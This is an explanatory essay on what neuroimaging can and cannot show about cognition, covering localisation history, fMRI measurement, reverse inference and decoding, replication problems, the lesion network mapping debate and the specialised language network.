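# Can neuroimaging explain cognition? Brain regions, situated thinking and the insides of neural networks

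## What does it mean to locate a mental function in the brain?

Localisation is the assignment of a mental function, such as recognising faces or understanding speech, to a particular part of the brain. For most of the nineteenth century, physicians relied almost entirely on the brains of dead patients to do this. Since the 1990s, researchers have usually used neuroimaging, a family of methods for recording a living brain from outside the skull. Thousands of studies have paired a mental task with an area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Researchers disagree about what such a pairing explains. Some see it as the beginning of a science of thinking. Others reply that it shows where thinking happens and little else, or that much of thinking depends on things outside the brain, such as notebooks, instruments and other people.

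### From Gall to Brodmann

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician working in Vienna around 1800, divided the mind into 27 faculties, including love of offspring and memory for words, and assigned each to its own organ on the surface of the brain. He believed that stronger faculties had larger organs, which pushed the skull outwards, so he could judge a person's character by feeling their head. His followers called this phrenology. The shape of the skull turned out not to reveal character, but the idea that different parts of the cortex do different things survived.

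Brain damage gave better evidence. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who had lost nearly all his speech but still understood much of what people said to him, and who had damage low in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood speech poorly. Wernicke argued that language results from simpler sensory and motor processes in different parts of the brain, connected by fibres, rather than from a single language organ. De Wit and Matheson (2022) credit him with effectively ending the search for localised faculties of Gall's kind. Since then, "localisation" could mean either finding a place for a whole ability or finding places for the simpler operations behind it.

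Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map divided the cortex into 52 areas by how their cells looked under the microscope, and researchers still use his numbers to report findings. Later anatomists have drawn many rival maps. Constable (2026) writes in *Structure–function relationships across scales* that human atlases now mostly have between 100 and 400 regions, and occasionally as many as 5,000, and that there is no generally agreed atlas for any species.

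### What the scanner measures

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Active neurons use more oxygen, and blood flow to the area then rises by more than the neurons need. Peter Fox and Marcus Raichle measured this surplus in 1986 and found that the share of oxygen that tissue took from the blood fell by 19% during stimulation (data reproduced in teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, NIMH, 2016). An active area therefore contains less oxygen-poor blood. Oxygen-poor blood weakens the MRI signal, so the signal rises when there is less of it.

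The scanner records this signal separately for each voxel, a box of tissue a few millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. It takes a picture about every two seconds, and the change in blood flow lags about five seconds behind the neurons' activity, as Michael Shermer explains in *Five Ways Brain Scans Mislead Us* (Scientific American, 2008).

The whole brain is active all the time, so scanning people during a single task yields no useful map. Researchers therefore compare two tasks. To study how people judge rhymes, for example, they ask volunteers to judge in some blocks of the session whether two words rhyme, and in others whether two words are in the same typeface. Both tasks involve seeing print, paying attention and pressing a button. Subtracting the typeface signal from the rhyme signal, voxel by voxel, should leave the activity specific to processing sounds.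 The researchers then run a statistical test on each voxel, average over the volunteers and colour the voxels that pass a threshold. The size of the coloured patches depends on the threshold, though Constable stresses that results can still be reproducible. Choosing the typeface task also requires a theory of what rhyming involves. For this reason, a commentary published by the radio station WVAS (2012) compares a scan image to a graph of churchgoing, which is useful but is not a picture of people worshipping.

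The colours on an fMRI map represent small differences in signal. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of 40 people during mental calculation and a control task. Where the fMRI signal rose, the average increase was 0.37%. In the same places, blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, much as the standard account predicts.

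Signal and oxygen use matched less well in single voxels. Among voxels with a significant rise in signal, 31% showed a fall in oxygen use, and among those with a significant drop in signal, 66% showed a rise in oxygen use. A replication with ten people again found mismatches, in 40% of the significant voxels. These mismatches make fMRI harder to interpret, although the oxygen figures are estimates from other kinds of MRI scan and are noisy at the scale of one voxel. A raised signal is still fair evidence that a patch of tissue is working harder, but a lowered signal is much weaker evidence that it is working less.

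Even a perfect measure of oxygen use would not show what the neurons were doing. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) describes monkey experiments in which the blood response stayed at full strength even though the neurons had stopped firing. The signal depends more on an area's input and internal processing than on its output. An area can therefore appear on a map while inhibition keeps its output low. Logothetis does not expect stronger scanners to remove this problem, because it comes from how cortical circuits work.

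### Damage and stimulation

A brain scan shows that activity in a region goes along with a task, but the region might not contribute to performing it. For example, its activity might reflect the task's difficulty while other regions carry out the task. To find out whether the region contributes, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether performance changes.

Strokes, tumours and injuries interfere with brain function by accident. Researchers most hope to find a double dissociation, which *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, defines as a pattern in which damage in one place impairs function A but spares function B, while damage elsewhere impairs B but spares A. Broca's and Wernicke's patients come close to this pattern, where A is producing speech and B is understanding it. Lesion results still support only a limited conclusion. *The return of the lesion for localization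 and therapy* explains that finding Y impaired after damage to X shows that damage to X is enough to impair Y, but damage somewhere else may be enough too.

Natural lesions also cross the borders between brain regions, and if two areas tend to be damaged together, nobody can tell which one mattered. When later researchers scanned the brains Broca had described at high resolution, they found larger and deeper damage than he had reported.

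Surgeons can locate functions more precisely. During some operations the patient stays awake and names pictures or moves a hand while the surgeon applies a weak current to the exposed brain, which briefly disables about five square millimetres of it. If speech stops, the surgeon marks the site and avoids cutting there. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* (Alexandratou, Sefcikova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 21 studies with 954 patients and 4,325 such sites. The sites for movement centred on the precentral gyrus in both hemispheres, the strip of cortex that textbooks have long associated with movement. This is about as strong as causal evidence from human brains gets, but surgeons can only stimulate the areas that an operation exposes. More than four in five patients in the awake-surgery studies also had slow-growing tumours, which give the brain time to reorganise, so some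 of these maps may show functions that had already moved.

### Three claims about mind and brain

Arguments over neuroimaging often slide between three claims:

- The mind is the brain. Philosophers call this the identity theory: remembering a name is a brain process in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge.
- Each mental function has its own region. This was the target of the psychologist William Uttal, who called modern brain mapping a new phrenology.
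- Imaging can explain thinking.

Showing that a mental function has no brain region of its own does not refute the identity theory, though critics sometimes write as if it did. Suppose that remembering a face draws on dozens of areas, and on a different set each time. Nobody will then find a memory centre, but all of those areas are still inside the head, and an identity theorist need only add that the process is large and changeable. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Your mind your brain*, the biophysicist Robert Shulman says that scientists can observe the brain activity necessary for one act of remembering but cannot locate memory as such, because the activity varies so much with context. His argument does not show that remembering happens outside the head.

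Finding a brain region for every mental function would not prove that the mind is the brain. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can hold that each of the soul's powers acts through its own part of the cortex.

Whether imaging explains thinking is a further matter again. Mike Page, in *What can’t functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006), points out that every serious theory of cognition already places it somewhere in the brain, so that finding different activity during different tasks is "gratifying but not surprising". His main complaint is that psychological theories often make no necessary prediction about where the activity should be. Take two theories of why people forget a shopping list, one on which memories fade with time and one on which new items interfere with old ones. Neither implies anything about which voxels will change, and until somebody adds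 an assumption that connects them to the brain, a map of the changes favours neither. (Working backwards, from an active region to the mental process that must have occurred, is called reverse inference and has troubles of its own.)

### Where something happens and how it works

A supermarket cash register illustrates the difference between knowing where a function happens and knowing how it works. The example comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who argued that fully understanding any information-processing device means understanding it at three levels.

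The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. In symbols:

a + 0 = a; a + b = b + a; (a + b) + c = a + (b + c); a + (−a) = 0.

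Marr says that these conditions define addition. Strictly they fit a wider class of operations, but they do rule out multiplying the prices.

The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the register gets the answer. To add 37 and 48 in ordinary numerals, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 4 and 1 to reach 85. A binary machine stores 37 as 100101 and reaches the same total by different steps. The hardware level concerns what physically carries out the steps, such as gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, using different hardware.

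Now imagine an engineer who may not open the register and has only a heat camera. She films it while it totals two prices, films it again while it prints the date, and subtracts the second recording from the first. She finds that one corner of the circuit board is warmer during the addition. This could be useful if the machine breaks, but she still does not know whether it works in decimal or binary, or why shops add up prices. Marr thought brain anatomy had much the same limits. He allowed that recordings from neurons can help to show what kind of representation a brain uses, but he urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from them before one knows what the brain has to compute. His own evidence about algorithms came mostly from behaviour, since different algorithms fail in different ways under difficult conditions. He thought some things, such as the afterimage of a light bulb,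 could be explained mostly by facts about hardware.

The engineer lacks what many philosophers of science would call a mechanistic explanation, which explains what a system does by its parts, what each part does and how they are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) distinguishes organisation from aggregation. The register's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, but its ability to add prices depends on how those parts are organised. Finding the warm corner is a step towards a mechanistic explanation because it identifies a candidate part. The engineer still has to find out what that part does and how it works with the keys, the memory and the display.

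Researchers disagree about how much localisation a mechanism needs. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, define mechanistic explanation as splitting a system into component operations and assigning those operations to places, and they argue that some good explanations in neuroscience do neither. The encyclopedia's minimal definition is looser and allows parts without clear boundaries, so under it a function can have a mechanism without having a region of its own.

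Which parts belong to a mechanism depends on what one is trying to explain. The cash drawer is irrelevant to how a cash register computes a total, but it is part of how the shop takes payment, along with the coins and the cashier. The system whose behaviour is being explained is called the unit of analysis, and people who argue against explaining thought by brain regions are very often arguing for a different unit of analysis.

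### The situated criticism

Suppose a cashier adds 37 and 48 on the back of a receipt. She writes 5, puts a small 1 above the tens column, then reads the 1 and writes 8, so she never has to keep the carried digit in her head. A brain scan would record activity as she wrote and read the 1, but it would not record the 1 on the paper.

Situated cognition is the family of views on which thinking must be studied as activity in a physical and social setting. Its quarrel with brain mapping goes roughly as follows:

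1. An account by regions explains a piece of thinking by identifying the parts of the brain that are active during it or necessary for it.
2. People do much of their thinking with tools, written and spoken language, and their surroundings, and without these they would think differently or fail.
3. These things are outside the brain, so an account by regions includes at most their effects on it.
4. Therefore an account by regions leaves out something on which much thinking depends.

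Critics draw three conclusions from this, and they are far from equally strong.

- The account by regions is incomplete. This follows from step 4 with nothing added.
- The account studies the wrong unit of analysis. For this a critic must also show that the performance worth explaining, here getting the bill right, belongs to the cashier with her pencil and receipt, and that studying her brain alone would miss how it comes about.
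- The account leaves out actual parts of the mind. For this a critic must show that the marks on the receipt are parts of her thinking and not merely causes of it, which is the thesis of extended cognition.

A neuroscientist can readily concede that research on the brain alone is incomplete; physiologists, after all, study the kidney without studying the water supply. The charge about the unit of analysis is more serious because it means that some research on thinking should not start from the brain at all, but a person can accept it and still believe that the mind is the brain. Only the conclusion about missing parts contradicts the identity theory.

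It is also the hardest to support by experiment. If the cashier slowed down when her pencil was taken away, that would show that she depends on it, but this dependence is already part of premise 2. Unplugging the register also stops the adding, even though the plug does none of it. A critic who wants to argue from dependence to constitution, the relation of a part to the process it belongs to, needs a principle for distinguishing parts from outside causes.

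### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. The numbers that the network computes internally while processing an input are its activations. Anyone with full access to the program can read and change all of them exactly, which no one can do with a brain. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) used this access to test lesion methods on a network. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal states and computations.

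## What can be inferred about thinking from a brain scan?

Nobody can read a living brain the way a programmer reads an artificial network, so researchers have to infer what they can about thinking from a scan. They do this in two directions.

In forward inference, researchers use differences in brain activity between tasks to choose between theories of the mental processes involved. Suppose one theory is that recalling a face and recalling a name are the same process, and a second is that they are different processes. If the two tasks produce clearly different patterns of activity, this supports the second theory. In reverse inference, researchers conclude that a mental process occurred because a region associated with it was active. For example, they might conclude that volunteers were afraid because a region that earlier studies linked to fear was active.

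### Reverse inference

Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, wrote that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used reverse inference to explain unpredicted activity. In one of his examples, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a deep brain structure they associated with reward, when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine. They concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

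This inference is not logically valid. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass does not prove that it rained, because someone may have left a sprinkler on. Similarly, reward may activate the striatum, but so may other things. Wet grass is still some evidence of rain, though, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

Let X mean that a task uses the process, and A that the region is active. The probability that both are true is P(A | X) × P(X): the chance that the task uses the process, times the chance that the region is active when it does. The same probability also equals P(X | A) × P(A). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by P(A) gives

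P(X | A) = P(A | X) × P(X) / P(A).

Since the region can be active either with the process or without it,

P(A) = P(A | X) × P(X) + P(A | not X) × P(not X).

P(X) is the prior, meaning how confident the researcher was before the scan that the task uses the process.

Suppose that a region is active in 80% of the tasks that use a process and in 40% of those that do not, and that the prior probability that a task uses the process is 0.5. Out of 100 tasks, 50 use the process, and 40 of these activate the region. The other 50 do not use it, but 20 of them also activate the region. So 40 of the 60 tasks with activity use the process, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With a prior of 0.2, 16 of the 48 tasks with activity use the process, which gives a probability of 0.33, so the process is still unlikely despite the activity. If the region were active in only 10% of the tasks without the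 process, a prior of 0.5 would rise to 40 out of 45, or 0.89.

The 80% is the same in all these cases, but the inference also depends on the rate of activity when the process is absent. Observing the activity multiplies the odds that the process occurred by the ratio of the two rates, which statisticians call the Bayes factor. This ratio is 2 in the first two cases and 8 in the last. An ordinary imaging experiment helps estimate only the 80%. To estimate the other rate, a researcher has to look at a wide range of tasks that don't involve the process.

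Poldrack made such an estimate for Broca's area and language, one of the most famous pairings of a region with a function in neuroscience. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between tasks from 749 published papers, for activity inside a cube 20 mm wide in Broca's area. He found it in 166 of the 869 comparisons that concerned language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). The Bayes factor was 2.3, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.69. By the usual convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

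The size of the region made a difference. With a cube of 4 mm the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and with one of 40 mm it fell to 1.7. Broca's area as researchers usually draw it has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so many everyday reverse inferences are probably weaker than Poldrack's figure suggests. His estimate has problems of its own. The database contained whatever researchers had chosen to study, and "language" is a very coarse label for a mental process. A region might say little about language in general and still be good evidence for something narrower, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. (Whether any regions are that selective is a large question in itself.)

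Researchers can also strengthen the inference by raising the prior. Poldrack's example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. Personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, produced more activity than impersonal ones in regions the researchers associated with emotion. The volunteers also took longer to call such an act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and the pattern was reversed for impersonal dilemmas. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, it gave some reason to expect emotion before anyone looked at the scans.

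Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish using reverse inference to find a hypothesis worth testing from using it as a reason to accept one. A Bayes factor of 2.3 is fine for finding hypotheses, because a wrong guess wastes only one experiment. The rat study went further and reported a conclusion.

### Decoding

In decoding, researchers train a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to predict a stimulus, task or mental state from a pattern of brain activity. For example, they might use one to tell whether a person is looking at a face or a house.

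1. They show a volunteer 100 faces and 100 houses, and turn each scan into a list of numbers, one for each voxel.
2. They set some of the scans aside and train the classifier on the rest. A simple classifier gives each voxel a weight, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "face" and one below zero means "house". Training adjusts the weights until most of the answers are right.
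3. They run the classifier on the scans they had set aside and count its correct answers. Guessing would get about 50% right.
4. They repeat this with different scans set aside, and check whether the average score is higher than chance would explain.

A classifier can pick up patterns that a voxel-by-voxel comparison would miss. For example, two voxels might read 5 and 4 for one face and 9 and 8 for another, but 4 and 5 for one house and 8 and 9 for another. Neither voxel reliably separates faces from houses, because both vary with something else, perhaps how alert the volunteer is. But the first reading minus the second is 1 for every face and −1 for every house.

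Decoding improves on other reverse inference because its error rate is measured. According to *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, ordinary task comparisons give no evidence that activity in an area is specific to one mental process, and researchers hope that decoding can supply it. But the error rate applies only to the categories the classifier was given. A classifier trained on faces and houses will label a scan of someone looking at a cat as one or the other. One trained to separate anxious from calm people may well label an excited person as anxious. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, a 2025 article on the law and ethics of brain data, uses anxiety to illustrate this risk. High scores have also tended to come from narrow tests. As of 2017, according to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical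 atlas of human cognition*, there was little evidence that such classifiers worked at new research sites, with new experimental designs or on new groups of people.

A high score also does not reveal how the brain does the task. It shows that the voxels together carry information about the stimulus, but, as *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* points out, it does not test which of them contribute.

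A deeper problem is that an experimenter may be able to read out information that the brain does not use. The engineer with the heat camera could train a classifier to tell from the warmth of the circuit board whether the cash register was adding prices or printing the date. The classifier might be right every time, but no later step in the register's working depends on that warmth. The philosophers Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued in *Decoding the Brain* (2019) that successful decoding is not, on its own, good evidence of what a pattern of activity represents for the brain.

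Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher had found a likely case of this in 2007. They asked volunteers to categorise objects that they saw only briefly, and the volunteers often made mistakes. The researchers could read the object's category from activity both in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital complex, which is further along the visual system. In the lateral occipital complex, but not in the early visual areas, the pattern was clearer when volunteers answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. This suggests that their answers depended on the pattern in the lateral occipital complex and not on the one that the researchers could read in the early areas. The finding is still a correlation. To be sure that the brain uses a pattern, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the answers change.

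### How reliable the findings are

Reverse inference and decoding are no more reliable than the data they start from, and researchers have tested those data in several ways since 2009.

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. For each voxel, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, and counted the voxel as active if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than one time in a thousand. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels met this threshold, including a small cluster in the salmon's brain. Testing that many voxels at one in a thousand should produce about eight false positives even if every voxel contains only independent noise. When the researchers applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels counted as active.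 The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so keeping the risk of any false positive at 5% here requires a threshold of about six in a million for each voxel.

Such corrections already existed, but by the team's count between a quarter and two fifths of imaging papers did not use them. By 2012 this had fallen to about a tenth. Some of the corrections were also faulty. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues compared groups of healthy people who had all rested in the scanner, so there was no real difference to find. Common methods for testing clusters of voxels for significance gave false positives in up to 70% of the comparisons, instead of the intended 5%. Programmers fixed an error in one of the software packages, and many researchers moved to stricter thresholds.

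Also in 2009, Edward Vul and colleagues examined a different kind of mistake. Studies of emotion and personality were reporting correlations above 0.8 between people's brain activity and measures such as questionnaire scores. These correlations seemed too high. A measurement whose results vary from day to day cannot correlate perfectly with anything, and the highest correlation one should expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of about 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.7 for the scan, the limit is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

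The team surveyed the researchers who wrote 55 papers, and more than half said that they had picked out the voxels that correlated most strongly with the questionnaire and then reported the correlation in just those voxels. This method produces high correlations even from pure noise. With 25 people and 10,000 voxels of noise, about fifteen voxels will correlate with any questionnaire at 0.6 or more, positively or negatively. Defenders of the studies replied that a voxel that passes a properly corrected test probably does have some relation to the questionnaire, and that only the size of the correlation is inflated. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the voxels with one set of data and measuring the correlation in another, and reviewers have since asked for this much more often.

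Even when a laboratory makes no obvious mistake, its results can depend on how it analyses the data. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked each team to test the same nine hypotheses about which regions would respond to gains and losses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, for three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. The disagreement came partly from the cutoff for significance. Before thresholding, many teams' maps looked much alike, and pooling them gave a more consistent picture. The researchers recommended that laboratories publish their maps without thresholds, share their data and code, and run more than one analysis. These practices have become more common but are far from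 universal.

Sample size is a particular problem for studies that link differences between people's brains to differences in how they behave. Scott Marek and colleagues (2022) pooled scans of about 50,000 people from three large projects and correlated features of the brain with measures such as intelligence and mental health. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. A typical study at the time had about 25 people, and in a sample that small a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to count as significant. A study of that size would therefore either miss a true correlation of 0.16 or greatly exaggerate it. Marek's team concluded that studies linking brain differences to behavior need thousands of people. Others have since shown that models combining many brain features can sometimes replicate with a few hundred. These findings don't apply directly to experiments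 that compare two tasks in the same people, where the effects are usually much larger and a small sample can be enough.

### Lesion network mapping

Brain damage can show that a region contributes to a task, which a scan cannot show, but patients with the same symptom often have damage in quite different places. To deal with this, researchers who use lesion network mapping assume that the damaged places belong to one network and try to find it with fMRI.

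The researchers start by looking up each patient's lesion in a connectome, a table of how closely activity in every pair of places in the brain rises and falls together. The table usually comes from scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, not from the patients. Each lesion yields a map of the places whose activity is normally in step with the damaged tissue. The researchers then average the maps of all the patients with the symptom and look for places that most of the maps share. They have published networks for addiction, migraine, psychosis and many other conditions, and some have used them to choose where to stimulate patients' brains.

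Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the method gives much the same network whatever the condition. They reduce the whole procedure to a single formula:

map = Σ (M × C).

Each row of M marks the places where one patient has damage, C is the connectome, and Σ sums the rows of the result. Researchers studying different conditions put in different lesions, but C stays the same. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the sum approaches the total of all the rows of C, which depends only on how strongly each place is connected to the rest of the brain.

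For example, suppose a connectome has four ordinary regions, each correlated at 0.1 with the others and at 0.6 with a fifth region, the hub. Patients with condition P have damage in regions 1 and 2, and patients with condition Q have damage in regions 3 and 4. Outside the damaged regions, the average connectivity map for each condition is 0.6 at the hub and 0.1 elsewhere. Anyone comparing the two maps might conclude that P and Q are disorders of the same network, even though the two groups have no damaged regions in common.

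Real lesions give similar results. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published networks and found that some areas, such as the insula on both sides of the brain, appeared in up to 74% of them. When they moved the lesions of several conditions to random places, the resulting maps correlated with the originals at 0.73 to 0.95. Nine basic features of the connectome explained 93% of the variation in the maps for which they had the lesion data. However, the published networks were far from identical. The average correlation between them was 0.40 in absolute value, which is still high for conditions with so little in common.

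Two leading users of the method, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School, responded within weeks. Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they reanalysed their own data with statisticians and concluded that their findings were specific to a disease, not a product of the mathematics. In their view, the critics had left out a standard step, the specificity test, which compares the map for one condition with maps from patients who have other conditions. They already knew about overlap between conditions and correct for it. Fox conceded that his group had never published a clear guide to how it makes this correction.

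Van den Heuvel's team had discussed the specificity test and saw little value in it. A large mixture of lesions from other conditions is close to a random scatter, so its map is close to the row totals of C. Comparing one condition with the mixture therefore mostly tests again whether that condition's map differs from a generic one. This is a fair description of the test, but it does not show that no condition's map differs from the generic one. A map that differs reliably contains some information about the condition, even if two such maps still look alike. František Váša of King's College London, who was on neither team, told Voyles Askham that the critique had not shown that the maps contain no such information, and that the truth lay somewhere in between.

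According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Fox has also argued that the most important test is whether the maps help patients, which several clinical trials are now examining. The trials may not settle this argument, because stimulating a well-connected area might help people with many conditions, and then a generic map would work as well as a specific one.

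Researchers have since replied by looking for a better comparison. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, a preprint from May, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each lesion to random places in the brain 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and roughly preserving the overlap between lesions. They then identified where the real map exceeded the random ones. This test is demanding for hubs because random lesions are connected to them too. The map for visual problems exceeded the random maps mainly in the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that sends it signals, the map for amnesia in areas that included the hippocampus, and the map for stuttering in the putamen, a structure involved in movement. No area passed the test for migraine, or for two sets of 100 lesions that should have had no common network, one artificial and the other a mixture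 of ten conditions.

This is good evidence that the method can find something specific to a symptom, but weaker evidence for the networks already published. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also compared maps with random lesions, and 70 of the 78 they tested failed. The migraine network, which failed in the test by Cui and colleagues, was one of the published networks in dispute, though with only 11 patients the test might have missed a real network. The visual result is reassuring but not much of a discovery, since doctors have known for more than a century that damage to the visual cortex impairs sight. For now, a published lesion network that nobody has compared with random lesions is weak evidence about its condition.

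### Can imaging choose between psychological theories?

Even if the data are sound, Mike Page's complaint that psychological theories often make no necessary prediction about where brain activity should be would still stand. The psychologist Max Coltheart raised a related doubt in 2006, when he concluded that functional neuroimaging had so far told researchers nothing about the mind. Page agreed with him, though he noted that most of the researchers who responded to Coltheart did not.

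Richard Henson, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, had defended imaging in 2005, and much of Page's article responds to him. Henson (2006) set out the defence again in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, with an example from memory research. People who recognise a word from a list sometimes remember seeing it, and sometimes just know that it was there. Single-process theories hold that the two experiences differ only in the strength of the memory, while dual-process theories hold that people use two kinds of memory, recollection and familiarity. Behavioural experiments had not settled which kind of theory was right.

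Henson and colleagues scanned 11 volunteers as they made these judgements. An area at the back of the brain, in the posterior cingulate, was more active when people remembered a word, and an area in the right frontal lobe was more active when they just knew it. Henson counts this as evidence for two processes. His argument assumes only that the same process does not move from one region to another within one experiment, so it does not depend on what either area normally does.

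Different activation maps for two conditions are not enough for this kind of argument, because a region may simply have missed the threshold in one condition. Henson therefore asks for a particular pattern. For example, two regions might both read 0 at baseline. In condition 1 the first region reads 3 and the second reads 1, and in condition 2 these readings are swapped. At least two processes must be involved, because a single process engaged more strongly in one condition than in the other could not produce these numbers. If activity in both regions rises with the process, the process must have been stronger in condition 1 to explain the first region's readings, but stronger in condition 2 to explain the second's. If activity in one region falls as the process gets stronger, the two regions should move in opposite directions from baseline, but both went up. Henson admits that few studies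 had reported tests that meet this standard.

Page disputes the assumption about regions. The auditory cortex is laid out roughly by pitch, so high and low notes activate different parts of it. By Henson's reasoning, hearing a high note and hearing a low note should involve different functions, but most psychologists would say that both are cases of detecting pitch. Henson had replied that detecting high notes and detecting low notes can be called two functions. Page objects that they are then different by definition, and the scan adds nothing. He also points out that any two things a person can tell apart must produce some difference in the brain, so with a good enough scanner, Henson's reasoning would give a new function for every pair.

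His other objection is that activity may be a by-product. Psychologists disagree about whether people must think of a number's meaning to read "7" aloud. A region associated with the meaning of numbers might well be active as they read. But someone who thinks the meaning is unnecessary can say that it comes to mind anyway and plays no part in the reading, and no number of further scans would refute this. Researchers also need methods that interfere with the brain. If people could still read numbers aloud when the region was disrupted, that would count against the theory that they need the meaning. Henson similarly says that forward inferences are stronger if damage to the same regions impairs the same task.

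The memory example shows how forward inference can go wrong and how researchers can correct it. Henson's group wondered whether the right frontal activity was unrelated to the kind of memory, since people who are unsure might check their answer more carefully. They ran another experiment in which volunteers also rated their confidence. The frontal area was most active when confidence was low, whether or not the word had been on the list. A theory with a single kind of memory, which the scans had seemed to count against, could therefore explain them if it added a process of checking. This repair made a prediction about brain activity that could have turned out false, and theories are repaired in the same way to fit reaction times and error rates, so the theory's survival supports Page less than it seems to. Henson asks only that any new explanation be specific enough to test.

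Research on reasoning gives some idea of how often imaging meets these conditions. Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, reviewed four studies that compared deduction, where the conclusion must follow from the premises, with induction, where it is only probable. Three of them used the same arguments for both tasks and changed only the question. All four found somewhat different patterns of activity for the two tasks. Heit takes this as a good case for dual-process theories of reasoning over single-process ones, although the difference may also reflect how often people answered "yes" in each task. Page and Coltheart are therefore too pessimistic if they mean that imaging can never favour one psychological theory over another. It can do so when the theories differ on whether two tasks use the same processes and researchers have ruled out simpler explanations.

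Many studies have instead tested whether reasoning activates the left or the right half of the brain, on the grounds that a theory of reasoning by logical rules suggests the left half, where language mostly is, while a theory of reasoning by mental pictures of the situation suggests the right. The results were mixed, and many studies found activity on both sides. Some supporters of the picture theory have argued that it also allows for activity on the left, because people must first understand the words of an argument. Heit doubts that supporters of either theory would give it up over such results.

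## Do mental functions have their own brain regions?

Researchers who expected logical reasoning to activate the left half of the brain were assuming that people reason with the same areas they use for language. Several laboratories have tested this by finding the language areas in each volunteer and then checking what else those areas respond to. They respond to hardly anything except language. This is the best evidence so far that a complicated mental ability can have its own part of the brain.

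### The language network

Researchers find a person's language areas by scanning their brain for a few minutes while the person reads sentences, such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake", and strings of made-up words, such as "u bizby acworrily mape". Both involve recognising letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The voxels that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) explain in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* that the exact comparison makes little difference. Comparing clear speech with muffled speech, or ordinary speech with the same speech played backwards, picks out the same areas.

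In most people the main areas are on the side of the left frontal lobe and along the left temporal lobe. Their position, size and shape vary a lot between people but are stable within one person. Two volunteers who returned to the scanner after about two and five years had nearly the same maps as before.

The variation between people matters because older studies lined up everyone's brains and averaged them voxel by voxel. Suppose that in Anna's brain voxel 1 responds only to language and voxel 2 only to difficult puzzles, and in Ben's it is the other way round. If each voxel's response is 2 for its own task and 0 for the other, both voxels average 1 for language and 1 for puzzles. The study would report two general-purpose areas, although Anna and Ben each have two specialised ones.

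Once researchers have found someone's language network, they measure its response to other tasks in a separate set of scans, which avoids the circularity that Vul's team had criticised. The network responds when people read, listen, follow sign language, speak or type, in many different languages. It responds little or not at all to music, arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code, faces or working out what someone else is thinking. It responds at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else that Fedorenko and her colleagues compare.

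Studies of people with brain damage can show whether the network is needed for these other tasks, which scans cannot. Extensive damage to the language areas causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak and understand language. If the damage is mostly confined to those areas, patients can still do arithmetic, solve reasoning problems and work out what other people believe. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia who could not use word order to tell who had done what to whom in a sentence. The men could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets.

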